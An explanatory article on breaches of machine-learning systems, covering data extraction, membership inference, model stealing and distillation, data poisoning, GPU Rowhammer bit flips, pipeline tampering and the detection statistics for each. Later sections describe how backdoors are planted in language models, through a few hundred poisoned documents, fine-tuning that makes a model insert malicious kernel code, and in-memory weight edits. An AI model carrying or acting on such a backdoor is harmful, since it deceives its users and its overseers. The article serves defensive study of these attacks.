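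Memorisation is a side effect of how language models learn. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. The model usually does this by learning general patterns. But a phone number follows no pattern, so the model can predict it well only by storing it. Someone who supplies the words that came before the number may then get the model to output it.

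Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated a large amount of text with the model and picked out passages that looked memorised, for instance because GPT-2 assigned them a much higher probability than a smaller model did. They then checked these passages against the web and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data. Many were word-for-word copies. One contained a real person's name and contact details, and some appeared in only one training document.

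Carlini and colleagues could confirm their findings because OpenAI checked them. An ordinary attacker has no such help and may struggle to tell real phone numbers from the convincing ones that language models invent. This limits the damage somewhat, but people whose real numbers come out are still exposed.

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. The answer can be damaging even if the attacker already has the record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on.

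*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2017) showed how to exploit this to find out whether a record was in a model's training data. The researchers trained several imitation models on data similar to the target's. Because they knew which records each imitation had trained on, they could train another model to distinguish the imitations' answers on those records from their answers on new ones. They then applied this model to the real target. It did better than guessing against models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and on hospital records. Models generally leaked more when they did much better on their training data than on new cases.

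A common measure of success is the attacker's advantage,

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

where the true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker wrongly places in the training set. Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack gives 1.

This number can mislead. Suppose a hospital trained its model on 1,000 patients from a town of 100,000 people. One attacker identifies 60% of the patients but also flags 40% of everyone else, for an advantage of 0.2. That amounts to 600 patients hidden among 39,600 other people, so an accusation is right only about 1.5% of the time. A second attacker identifies 20% of the patients and never flags anyone else. The advantage is again 0.2, but this attacker knows 200 people's diagnoses for certain. An assessor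 should therefore ask for the false-positive rate as well as the advantage. (Developers can limit how much a model learns from any one record, usually at some cost in accuracy.)

### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a model from its replies to queries. For a simple model, this is school algebra. Suppose the bank's fraud model calculates the probability *p* that a payment is fraudulent from *d* features of the payment, such as its amount and time, using the formula

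log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₐ*x*ₐ + *b*, with *a* = *d*.

The *x*'s are the features, and the *w*'s and *b* are the secret weights, so a model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns. Each query that returns an exact probability gives the attacker one equation. With 20 features, 21 suitable queries are enough to solve for all the weights. If the bank returns only "approve" or "decline", each reply contains far less information, so the attacker needs many more queries. The reconstruction of BigML's credit-risk model shows that such an attack can be practical against a commercial service.

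An attacker can't solve for all the weights of a large language model this way, but may be able to get some of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues targeted the last layer, which turns a model's internal list of numbers into a score for every possible next token. The internal list is much shorter than the list of scores, and its length limits how many independent ways the scores can vary. By collecting enough replies and counting those ways, the researchers worked out the length of the internal list, which OpenAI had kept secret for some of its models. They also recovered the last layer itself, up to a mathematical transformation they couldn't determine, but not the rest of the weights. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

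A rival may be able to copy a model's behavior without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Developers often distill their own models legitimately, but in February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had distilled theirs. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic claimed that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Google described one attack of 100,000 queries.

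The US government has since made this accusation too. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleged that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) relays warning signs that include accounts running around the clock and new subscriptions reaching their maximum use almost immediately.

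The companies and government making these claims have a commercial and political interest in them, and some details are puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but they date R1's release to early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year. Perhaps they mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. The practice also isn't confined to China. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output in training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

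It is also unclear how good the copies are. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memo of April 2026 warned that they appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. But the same memo said they don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Copying a model from millions of its answers therefore gives a rival a less certain result than stealing the weights, which provides the original model.

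Distillation is hard for an assessor to classify. The developer has lost something valuable, but its weights are still secret, and it sold the answers to anyone with an account. The case for calling this a loss of confidentiality is stronger when the rival extracts something the developer meant to hide, such as the full reasoning behind an answer, which the agencies say some of the companies obtained. Otherwise, it looks more like a breach of the terms of use. Calling every bulk query campaign a theft of the model would equate it with breach A, in which the intruder has the weights file.

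### Why stolen weights can expose training data

Anyone who steals the weights can carry out the attacks on training data more effectively. The developer of an online model can limit the number of queries, block replies that contain personal details and close suspicious accounts. These safeguards don't work against a copy on the thief's own computer. The thief can generate text unobserved for months and read the exact probability the model gives to every token, even if the online service shows only the finished answer.

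Suppose the thief has the records of patients who might be in the training set. The thief can measure how well the stolen model predicts each record, and an unusually good prediction suggests that the model was trained on it. This is still an inference, and it reveals little if the model has memorised little of its training data. But a company that loses only its weights can't assume that its training data are safe. A model trained on a Fireworks customer's private data may reveal some of them even if the thief never opened the dataset.

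Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them. An assessor who finds that an intruder copied the weights should therefore also record possible losses of training data and design knowledge, with lower confidence than for the weights.

### The model still works, and the secret is still out

Copying the weights in breach A didn't change the bank's model, so its clean accuracy (the share of ordinary, untampered test cases it gets right) stayed the same. Queries usually don't change a model either, unless it learns from its users, as Tay did.

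A real breach can also involve theft without evidence of tampering. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirmed unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials but reported no evidence of tampering with public models. This does not prove that nobody tampered with them, but the company could report the two findings separately because they rest on different evidence.

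The bank can repair the damage from breaches B and C by restoring a clean copy of the weights, although it can't recover the money it lost in the meantime. Restoring the weights doesn't help after breach A, because the thief still has what was stolen. The bank can replace stolen passwords and keys, but the service that issued them has to cancel the old ones. As UA.News notes, deleting a leaked key from a database doesn't stop it from working. The bank can also rewrite its system instructions and retire the stolen model, but the thief's copy of the model will keep running. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

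Stolen weights lose value as the field advances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved about every eight months the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance. At that pace, a model that cost $78 million in computing would cost about $10 million to match two years later, even if computing got no cheaper. Personal records don't lose their sensitivity in the same way. Uber offered the affected drivers free credit monitoring, which may warn them if somebody misuses their details but can't get the details back.

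## How does a breach make a model perform worse?

A thief who copies a model leaves it as good as it was. To make it worse, an intruder has to change something: the examples it learns from, its weights, the data and settings around it, or the computing power it can use. Each of these can raise the system's expected loss on ordinary inputs,

E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)].

This is the risk formula from machine learning theory, applied to the bank. As before, *x* is an input, *y* is the correct answer and E is the average over *D*, here the payments that honest customers and everyday fraudsters send. But *f* now covers the whole system instead of the model alone, so *f*(*x*) is what the bank does with the payment. *L* is the loss from that decision, which can be measured in dollars.

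The measured harm of a breach depends on the choice of *L*. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank $200 and a wrongly blocked payment costs it $5 in staff time. Before any breach, the 200 missed frauds cost $40,000 a day, or 4 cents per payment. Breach B, which corrupts the model so that it misses 800, raises the cost per payment to 16 cents. If an intruder instead made the model block 600 honest payments a day, the same number of extra mistakes would cost $3,000 a day instead of $120,000.

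The bank also has to decide what happens when the model gives no answer in time. If it approves those payments, every fraud among them goes through, at an average cost of 40 cents per payment. When a share *q* of payments gets no answer, the expected loss in cents is

4(1 − *q*) + 40*q*.

If *q* is 5%, this is 5.8 cents, 45% more, although the model still catches 90% of the fraud it checks. (Declining the payments would be worse, because the bank would turn away about 50,000 honest ones a day.) The bank therefore needs to track missing answers separately from wrong ones.

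### Poisoned training data

Indiscriminate poisoning corrupts training data to make a model worse in general. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe the attacker's task as one optimisation inside another:

choose *P* to maximise Loss(*V*, *w*\*), where *w*\* minimises Loss(*T* ∪ *P*, *w*).

The developer trains on the real data *T* together with the poisoned data *P*, which produces the weights *w*\* that best fit the mixture. The attacker picks *P* so that those weights perform as badly as possible on separate, clean data *V*. This is hard because a poisoned example affects the result only through training, so the attacker has to predict how it will change the weights.

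Lu and colleagues let the attacker add examples but not change existing ones, because changing them would require breaching the developer's database. Adding examples can be cheap when a developer collects data from the web. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address controls what later users download from it. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), also signed by agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, reports that buying enough addresses for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and cost as little as $60 for one dataset. The bank trains on its own payment records, so an attacker who wants to relabel last year's frauds as honest has to break in.

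Even then, the damage may be modest. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers usually study a general loss of performance through label flipping, in which the attacker mislabels some of the training examples. Lu and colleagues found that this attack and others that need only the training data are weak and often fail against deep neural networks.

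*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that poisoning cut a deep neural network's accuracy at classifying images from 92.3% to 65.1%. In a model that detects insurance fraud, it cut the share of frauds caught from 88% to 47%, and accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. But the fraud figures are weak evidence of how much poisoning harms such a model. Combined with the reported F1 scores (F1 balances the share of frauds caught against the share of alarms that are correct), they imply that about 8% of the test claims were fraudulent before the poisoning and about 20% after it. Either the two tests used different mixes of claims or some of the numbers are wrong.

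Indiscriminate poisoning is also fairly easy to notice. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) points out that when a customer outsources a model's training and then validates the result, a model with such general damage would fail the check. An intruder in the bank's database might get around this by relabelling the test records in the same way as the training records, so that the model's wrong predictions match the wrong test labels.

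### One changed bit

An intruder who can overwrite the weights file can ruin a model by filling the file with random numbers. Surprisingly, someone without access to the file can do nearly as much damage.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, attacked the copy of a model's weights held in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) while the model runs. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows of cells. Reading one row very rapidly makes charge leak from cells in nearby rows, which can flip a bit there from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

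In their experiment, the attacker and the victim shared an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker could run programs on the GPU but had no permission to change the victim's data. The researchers searched four sections of the memory and found eight bits they could flip. They then got the victim's model to load into memory that included one of these bits, flipped the bit and measured the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They repeated this for five well-known image classifiers and four of the bits. For each combination, they made 50 attempts, each changing a different weight, and reported the largest drop in accuracy.

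Two of the four bits destroyed all five classifiers, and the other two had almost no effect. The reason is how the computer stores a weight. These models used 16-bit numbers, in which one bit gives the sign, five bits give an exponent *e* and ten bits give a fraction *m*. The value is

±2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024).

The top bit of the exponent is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. That bit is 0 in any weight smaller than 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network.

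| Bit flipped from 0 to 1 | What happens to a weight of 0.02 | Average accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays at 0.02 | 71.26% |
| Top bit of the exponent | Becomes about 1,311 | 0.08% |
| A middle bit of the fraction | Becomes about 0.021 | 71.24% |

A layer of a network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. A weight of 1,311 among others of around 0.02 can dominate the sum, and later layers then receive a huge number that has little to do with the picture. The damaged models were slightly less accurate than random guessing among 1,000 categories, which would be right 0.1% of the time.

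Reporting the worst of 50 attempts slightly exaggerates what a single flip does. With one of the destructive bits, the models had on average lost more than 99% of their accuracy after eight attempts. The attacker doesn't need to know which weight the flip will hit, although planting a backdoor takes a more careful choice of weights. However, the researchers found no flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and RTX 3080, and for models with 32-bit weights, none of the flips landed on the critical bit.

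If this happened to the bank, comparing its stored weights file with an approved copy would show nothing wrong, because the damage would exist only in the GPU's memory.

### Error correction and its limits

The GPUHammer experiment ran with error correction (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra check bits that let the GPU repair a single flipped bit in a small block of memory. NVIDIA responded by urging customers to turn ECC on (The Hacker News, 2025). Lin, Qu and Saileshwar agreed that this would stop their attack, but found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

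Others have since produced bit flips in the same type of memory. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that a team from UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech used them to take control of the host computer. *GPUBreach* (2026) did much the same on an A6000. These attacks confirm the hardware weakness, but they were meant to take control of the machine, so they don't repeat the test of how a flip affects a model's accuracy.

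The Toronto group behind GPUHammer then defeated ECC as well. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) increased the number of flips on an A6000 from 16 per gigabyte to more than 114,000. At that rate, two bits sometimes flip in the same block, an error ECC can detect but can't repair. The GPU then stops every program running on it and needs a reset. With ECC on, the researchers could cause about one such crash an hour and estimated that a cloud machine under attack would be down for about 5.5 hours a day.

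With ECC, most of the damage is therefore missing answers rather than wrong ones. This is usually better for the bank, because a crash sets off alarms that a corrupted model may not. However, ECC can misidentify three flips in one block as a single flip and "repair" it wrongly, leaving corrupted data in use. Triple flips are rare. In tests on four GPU models with ECC off, the researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips. They found neither on the newer GPUs they tried. NVIDIA still recommends ECC but says it isn't a complete defence, according to updated guidance relayed by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers. NVIDIA also advises customers to monitor error counts and isolate the GPU from the host computer's memory.

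### Tampering around the model

Before the bank's model receives a payment, other software prepares the data, for instance by converting currencies and working out how far the shop is from the cardholder's home. The model then gives the payment a fraud score, and a setting determines how high that score must be for the bank to block the payment. An intruder who changes the software or the setting can make the system perform worse without changing the model's weights.

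Suppose the bank blocks payments that score above 0.5, and the intruder changes the threshold to 0.9. The model gives every payment the same score as before, but frauds that score between 0.5 and 0.9 now go through. Or suppose the intruder switches the distance calculation from miles to kilometres. A shop 10 miles from home now has a distance of 16, which the model treats as 16 miles because it was trained on distances in miles. If the model gives distant purchases higher scores, the bank will block more payments from honest customers.

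A chatbot that looks up answers in the bank's documents has the same weakness. If an intruder replaces the current list of fees with an old one, the chatbot will quote the wrong fees as fluently as the right ones. The NSA also lists metadata (the notes on what a dataset contains and how it was collected) as a target, because engineers who rely on false notes will misread the data.

Engineers can easily miss this kind of damage if they test the model on its own with correctly prepared inputs. To find it, they have to send raw payments through the whole chain and check the bank's final decision. For the chatbot, they have to check its answers against a list of fees that the intruder couldn't reach.

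### Running out of computing power

A system can also fail because it has too much work. A million payments a day is about 11.6 a second. Suppose the server can process 20 a second. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average time to get an answer is

1 / (capacity − arrivals),

which here is 1 / (20 − 11.6), or about 0.12 seconds. If an attacker adds 8 requests a second, it rises to 1 / (20 − 19.6), or 2.5 seconds. Traffic has grown by about 70%, but the wait is 21 times as long. With one more request every two seconds, arrivals exceed capacity and the queue keeps growing until payments start to time out.

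The attacker can also send fewer requests that each need more computation. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so a very long answer occupies a processor for much longer than a short one. An ordinary customer can do this without breaking in. An attacker who has breached the system can also shut down some of the servers or, as in LLMjacking, use stolen credentials to run other work on capacity that the owner needs.

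Accuracy tests usually miss this too, because engineers can run them on a lightly loaded machine and wait for every answer. The bank has to measure the live service and count late answers as missing.

### Attack or drift?

Models also get worse without any attack, through what engineers call drift. Customers start shopping in new places and fraudsters invent new tricks, so the payments the model processes look less and less like the ones it was trained on.

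NSA's guidance suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and that abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but drift can also be sudden. The guidance's own examples of drift include a switch from miles to kilometres, which would happen in an instant, and a merger, which could change the data almost as suddenly. An intruder could also make the model decline as slowly as drift would by relabelling a few hundred training records before each monthly update.

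The bank can use the formula for expected loss to design a better test. Drift changes *D*, the payments that people send, whereas tampering changes *f*, what the bank does with a given payment. The bank can therefore save a few thousand old payments that it knows to be fraudulent or legitimate, keep them where an intruder can't alter them, and regularly run them through the live system. If the system catches fewer of these frauds than it did last month, drift can't be the reason, because the payments are the same.

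Such a fall would show that the system had changed, but not who changed it, because a software bug or a legitimate update could have the same effect. The test would also miss a change outside the bank, such as a data supplier's switch to kilometres, because the saved payments still contain the old units.

### How much damage can the bank notice?

To detect a decline on current payments, the bank needs some that it knows are fraudulent. Suppose the catch rate falls from its usual 90% to 87%, so that 60 more frauds get through each day. The bank wants a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that a model that hasn't declined sets off the alarm in 5% of checks, and a power of 80%, meaning that the bank detects the fall four times out of five.

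In a sample of *n* frauds, the measured catch rate varies by chance around the true rate *p*, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To keep false alarms at 5%, the bank sets its alarm line 1.645 standard deviations below 90%. To notice the fall 80% of the time, it needs that line to be 0.842 standard deviations above 87%. The two distances have to fit into the gap of 3 percentage points:

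1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / *n*) + 0.842 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / *n*) = 0.03.

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ((1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.336) / 0.03)² ≈ 670.

The alarm line is then at about 88.1%. Because the gap is squared, small declines take far more data to detect than large ones.

| Catch rate falls from 90% to | Labelled frauds needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 70 |
| 87% | About 670 |
| 89% | About 5,700 |

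At 2,000 frauds a day, 670 occur in about eight hours, but the bank learns about many missed frauds only when customers complain, perhaps weeks later. If the labels take 30 days to arrive, a model with a catch rate of 87% will have missed 1,800 extra frauds before the check can begin. Using only the labels that arrive early would overstate the catch rate, because the bank hears about blocked frauds sooner than missed ones. If it knows about all of one day's 1,740 blocked frauds but only half of the 260 missed ones, the damaged model appears to catch 93%.

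The calculation also assumes that frauds are independent. If one gang tries the same trick 200 times, the model will probably catch nearly all of those payments or nearly none, so they carry much less information than 200 unrelated frauds. If the catch rate normally varies by a point from month to month, no amount of data will make a one-point fall look unusual.

Uneven damage is easier to hide. Suppose 1% of frauds involve gift cards, and an intruder cuts the catch rate for those from 90% to 30%. The overall rate falls by only 0.6 points, to 89.4%, and the bank would need about 15,700 labelled frauds to notice. It would notice much sooner if it tracked gift cards separately, because 14 of the 20 gift-card frauds each day would get through instead of two. But the bank doesn't know in advance which category to watch. If it tracks 100 categories and keeps the 5% false-alarm rate for each, it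 will get about five false alarms every time it checks.

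## How does a breach plant a weakness that crafted inputs exploit?

If the damage were confined to gift cards, the bank could catch it by counting gift-card fraud separately. It can't measure the harm from a backdoor this way, because no payment carries the marker until the attacker sends one. The bank has to start from the changes an attacker could make to a payment rather than from the payments it usually receives.

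### Worst-case loss and attack success rate

The expected loss on ordinary inputs, E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)], averages over payments as they arrive. The worst-case loss assumes that an attacker alters each one first:

E[max over allowed changes *d* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*)].

For each payment *x*, one finds the change *d* that makes the system's error largest, and then averages these errors. The correct answer *y* stays the same, because a fraudulent payment is still fraudulent after the thief lowers the amount by a few dollars. The allowed changes are the ones a given attacker could make. A fraudster can choose the amount and time of a payment, for instance, but not how long the cardholder has been a customer. For a photograph, the limit is usually on how much the pixel values may change. For text, *d* is an edit such as an added phrase.

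An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the ordinary loss. The gap between them can be very large, as with the school bus image that a model classified as an ostrich.

Testers can rarely compute the maximum exactly, because there are too many possible changes to try. What they can do is run an attack and report its attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that produce the attacker's intended output / all attempts.

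A low attack success rate is only weak evidence that a model is safe. A clumsy attacker might succeed 5% of the time against a model that a better attacker would beat almost every time. For example, an attacker with a stolen copy of the weights can take as long as they need to search for changes to an input that work.

Clean accuracy doesn't involve an attacker, so it can stay the same while the other two measures get much worse. Suppose a fraudster can change the amount of a payment by up to 10%, and the loss is 1 for each fraud that passes and 0 for each one the bank blocks. The figures below are illustrative.

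| Share of frauds that pass | As first written | With the best change to the amount | With the marker added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Model with a backdoor | 10% | 25% | 99% |
| Generally weakened model | 10% | 55% | 10% |

The middle column shows the worst-case loss, which misses the backdoor because the list of allowed changes covers only the amount. If the tester added the marker to the list, the second model's figure would rise to at least 99%, but the tester would have to know about the marker or guess it.

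Unlike the backdoor, the general weakening helps every fraudster who tries a few different amounts, including those who have never heard of the breach.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose the intruder adds 500 records to the bank's training data. Each describes a typical fraudulent payment with the marker added, but is labelled honest. No other record has the marker, so the model can learn to approve marked payments without getting any others wrong.

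Backdoors need far less poisoned data than general sabotage, probably in part because the marked records aren't outnumbered by similar records with the right label. If the intruder relabels ordinary frauds as honest, many similar frauds still have the right label, and the model mostly learns the majority label.

Until recently, researchers thought that size might protect large language models from poisoning. They usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, so a model trained on more text would take more poison to attack. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

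*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

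Each poisoned document began with a passage from a normal one, followed by a short trigger keyword and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the keyword appeared and then produce gibberish. They chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it during training. Anthropic explains that many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can be measured reliably only after further training for that task.

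To test a model, they gave it 300 prompts with and without the keyword and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so it is low for fluent text and very high for gibberish. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down.

With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

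### How precise is a backdoor?

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They recorded three rates:

- clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model stayed in English
- attack success rate, the share of prompts with the trigger on which it switched
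- near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which it stayed in English

The attack success rate reached almost 100%, and the other two rates didn't suffer.

They then tested an attack closer to what a criminal might want. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned model scored about the same on standard ability tests as one fine-tuned on clean data.

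The experiments by Souly and colleagues leave open whether 250 documents are enough to take control of a commercial chatbot. Developers put a model through a lot of further training before they release it, and the researchers didn't test whether their backdoors would survive that. When they continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell. They also planted only simple behaviours, and nobody knows yet whether a more complicated one, such as misusing a company's software in particular circumstances, would take more documents. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than many models now in use.

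An outsider would also have to get the 250 documents into the developer's training data and past its filters, which the experiment took for granted. An intruder who has already broken into the storage for that data could do this much more easily.

### Ten examples and $100

An attacker can also start from a finished model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and fine-tune a backdoor into it. The attacker can then offer the altered model to others, or breach a company and replace the copy it already uses with the altered one.

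In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tried planting a weakness in a model through fine-tuning. According to Digital Trends, she first taught the model to use different JavaScript conventions from the ones its user asked for. She then fine-tuned it to write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model do this reliably. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

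Neither Digital Trends nor Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, a Bulgarian news report, names the model used in the experiment, describes a trigger or gives a success rate. Paxton-Fear said she had planted a backdoor, which would mean that the model wrote insecure code only after a secret signal. If it wrote insecure code for everyone, it was worse at programming on ordinary requests, in a way that suited an attacker, and a routine security review of the code it wrote would have a fair chance of finding the problem.

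Semgrep concluded from the work that publishing a model's weights hardly helps anyone predict what the model will do, because no one can reverse-engineer a model the way engineers reverse-engineer a conventional program. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* disputes that reasoning. It argues that reverse engineering is a remedy for secrecy, while a poisoned model is a problem of integrity, which calls for a verified history of where the model came from, training that others can repeat, and seals that reveal tampering. Both sides want proof of a model's origins, so their disagreement has little bearing on how easy the poisoning was.

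Better evidence on that point comes from *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, in which a researcher at the security company AISLE fine-tuned backdoors into five open-weight models of different designs. When asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models inserted the malicious code every time. They behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. AISLE sells security, so it has a reason to make the threat look serious, but it at least states the trigger and the success rate.

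The trigger in AISLE's experiment is a topic rather than a password, so kernel programmers would set it off during normal work, without the attacker sending anything. For them, the backdoor is a loss of effectiveness on ordinary inputs, like the self-driving car's trouble with winter hats. It would have no practical effect on other users.

Someone with access to the weights can also edit them more directly. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by altering a kind of built-in memory that some newer language models use to recall facts. They changed about 0.02% of the model's weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), which would be 1.4 million weights in a model with 7 billion. This is far more than the single bit needed to wreck an image classifier, because the attacker has to add a new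 behaviour without changing the old ones.

### Choosing the answer in memory

The GPUHammer attackers could flip a bit in a running model's weights but had little control over which weight they hit. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated a more precise attack. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, its researchers changed selected weights in the memory of an Nvidia computing platform while a model was running. After one change, the model gave a far higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another case, the model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user would have noticed nothing.

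For this attack to work, the attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach an auxiliary computer, either a data processing unit, which handles traffic in a data centre, or a baseboard management controller, which lets staff manage a server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. The attacker can then read and rewrite the machine's memory, including the weights.

Nvidia responded that it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong protections on memory access can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says they depend on how customers configure and use them. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts CNN consulted, said the method was fundamentally the same as other attacks that access memory directly, and saw no reason to doubt the results. The demonstration is therefore better evidence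 of what an intruder with deep access can do than of how often intruders get that access.

It also fits awkwardly among the three harms. The attacker chose the answer, as in adversarial manipulation, but the user asked an ordinary question and the report mentions no trigger. Under the definitions used here, this is a loss of effectiveness on one subject. A hospital could detect it by regularly asking its chatbot about chest pain, but it wouldn't know which secret phrase to try when testing for a backdoor. The same access would presumably let an intruder install a backdoor too.

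### Weakening a model against everyone

A general weakening, which has no trigger, moves the model's decisions closer to the point where they would change, so smaller alterations can fool it. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) did this to image classifiers that came with a mathematical guarantee against crafted inputs.

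The guarantee works by voting. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, no small change to the image can overturn it. The certified radius is the size of change that the system provably tolerates:

*r* = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is the winner's share of the vote and *p*₂ is the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If *σ* is 0.5, the radius is about 1.16 when the winner leads by 99% to 1%, and about 0.42 when it leads by 80% to 20%. The system's answer and accuracy are the same in both cases, but in the second it tolerates little more than a third as much change.

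Mehra and colleagues set up the poisoning as one optimisation inside another, like the indiscriminate attack on neural networks, but the attacker chooses the poison to shrink the average radius. They altered training images of a single class, such as ships, too faintly for a person to notice, and left the labels correct. The developer then trained on the mix of altered and unaltered images with one of three methods designed to resist crafted inputs. One of these trains on the worst alterations it can find, to try to minimise the worst-case loss directly.

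The average radius for the chosen class fell by between 25% and 89%, depending on the images, the training method and the noise. Accuracy also fell, although in principle the radius could have shrunk without this. In the most severe case, the system correctly classified 27% of ships, down from 86%.

One of the mildest cases comes closer to pure weakening. For handwritten 8s, the average radius fell from 1.408 to 1.037, and accuracy fell from 99.2% to 93.8%. Some of the fall in the radius is just lost accuracy, because a misclassified image counts as having a radius of zero. Dividing each average radius by the matching accuracy removes that effect and gives the average for correctly classified 8s, which fell from about 1.42 to 1.11, or 22%. Most of the damage was therefore real weakening. Since 8 is only one digit in ten, overall accuracy would have dropped by about half a percentage point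 if the other digits were unaffected, which might not have worried a developer who looked only at the overall figure.

A system may tolerate more change than anyone can prove, so a smaller guarantee doesn't show that attacks have become easier. Mehra and colleagues therefore also attacked some of the models. For ships, the average change needed to fool the system fell by more than 90%, from 1.754 to 0.132.

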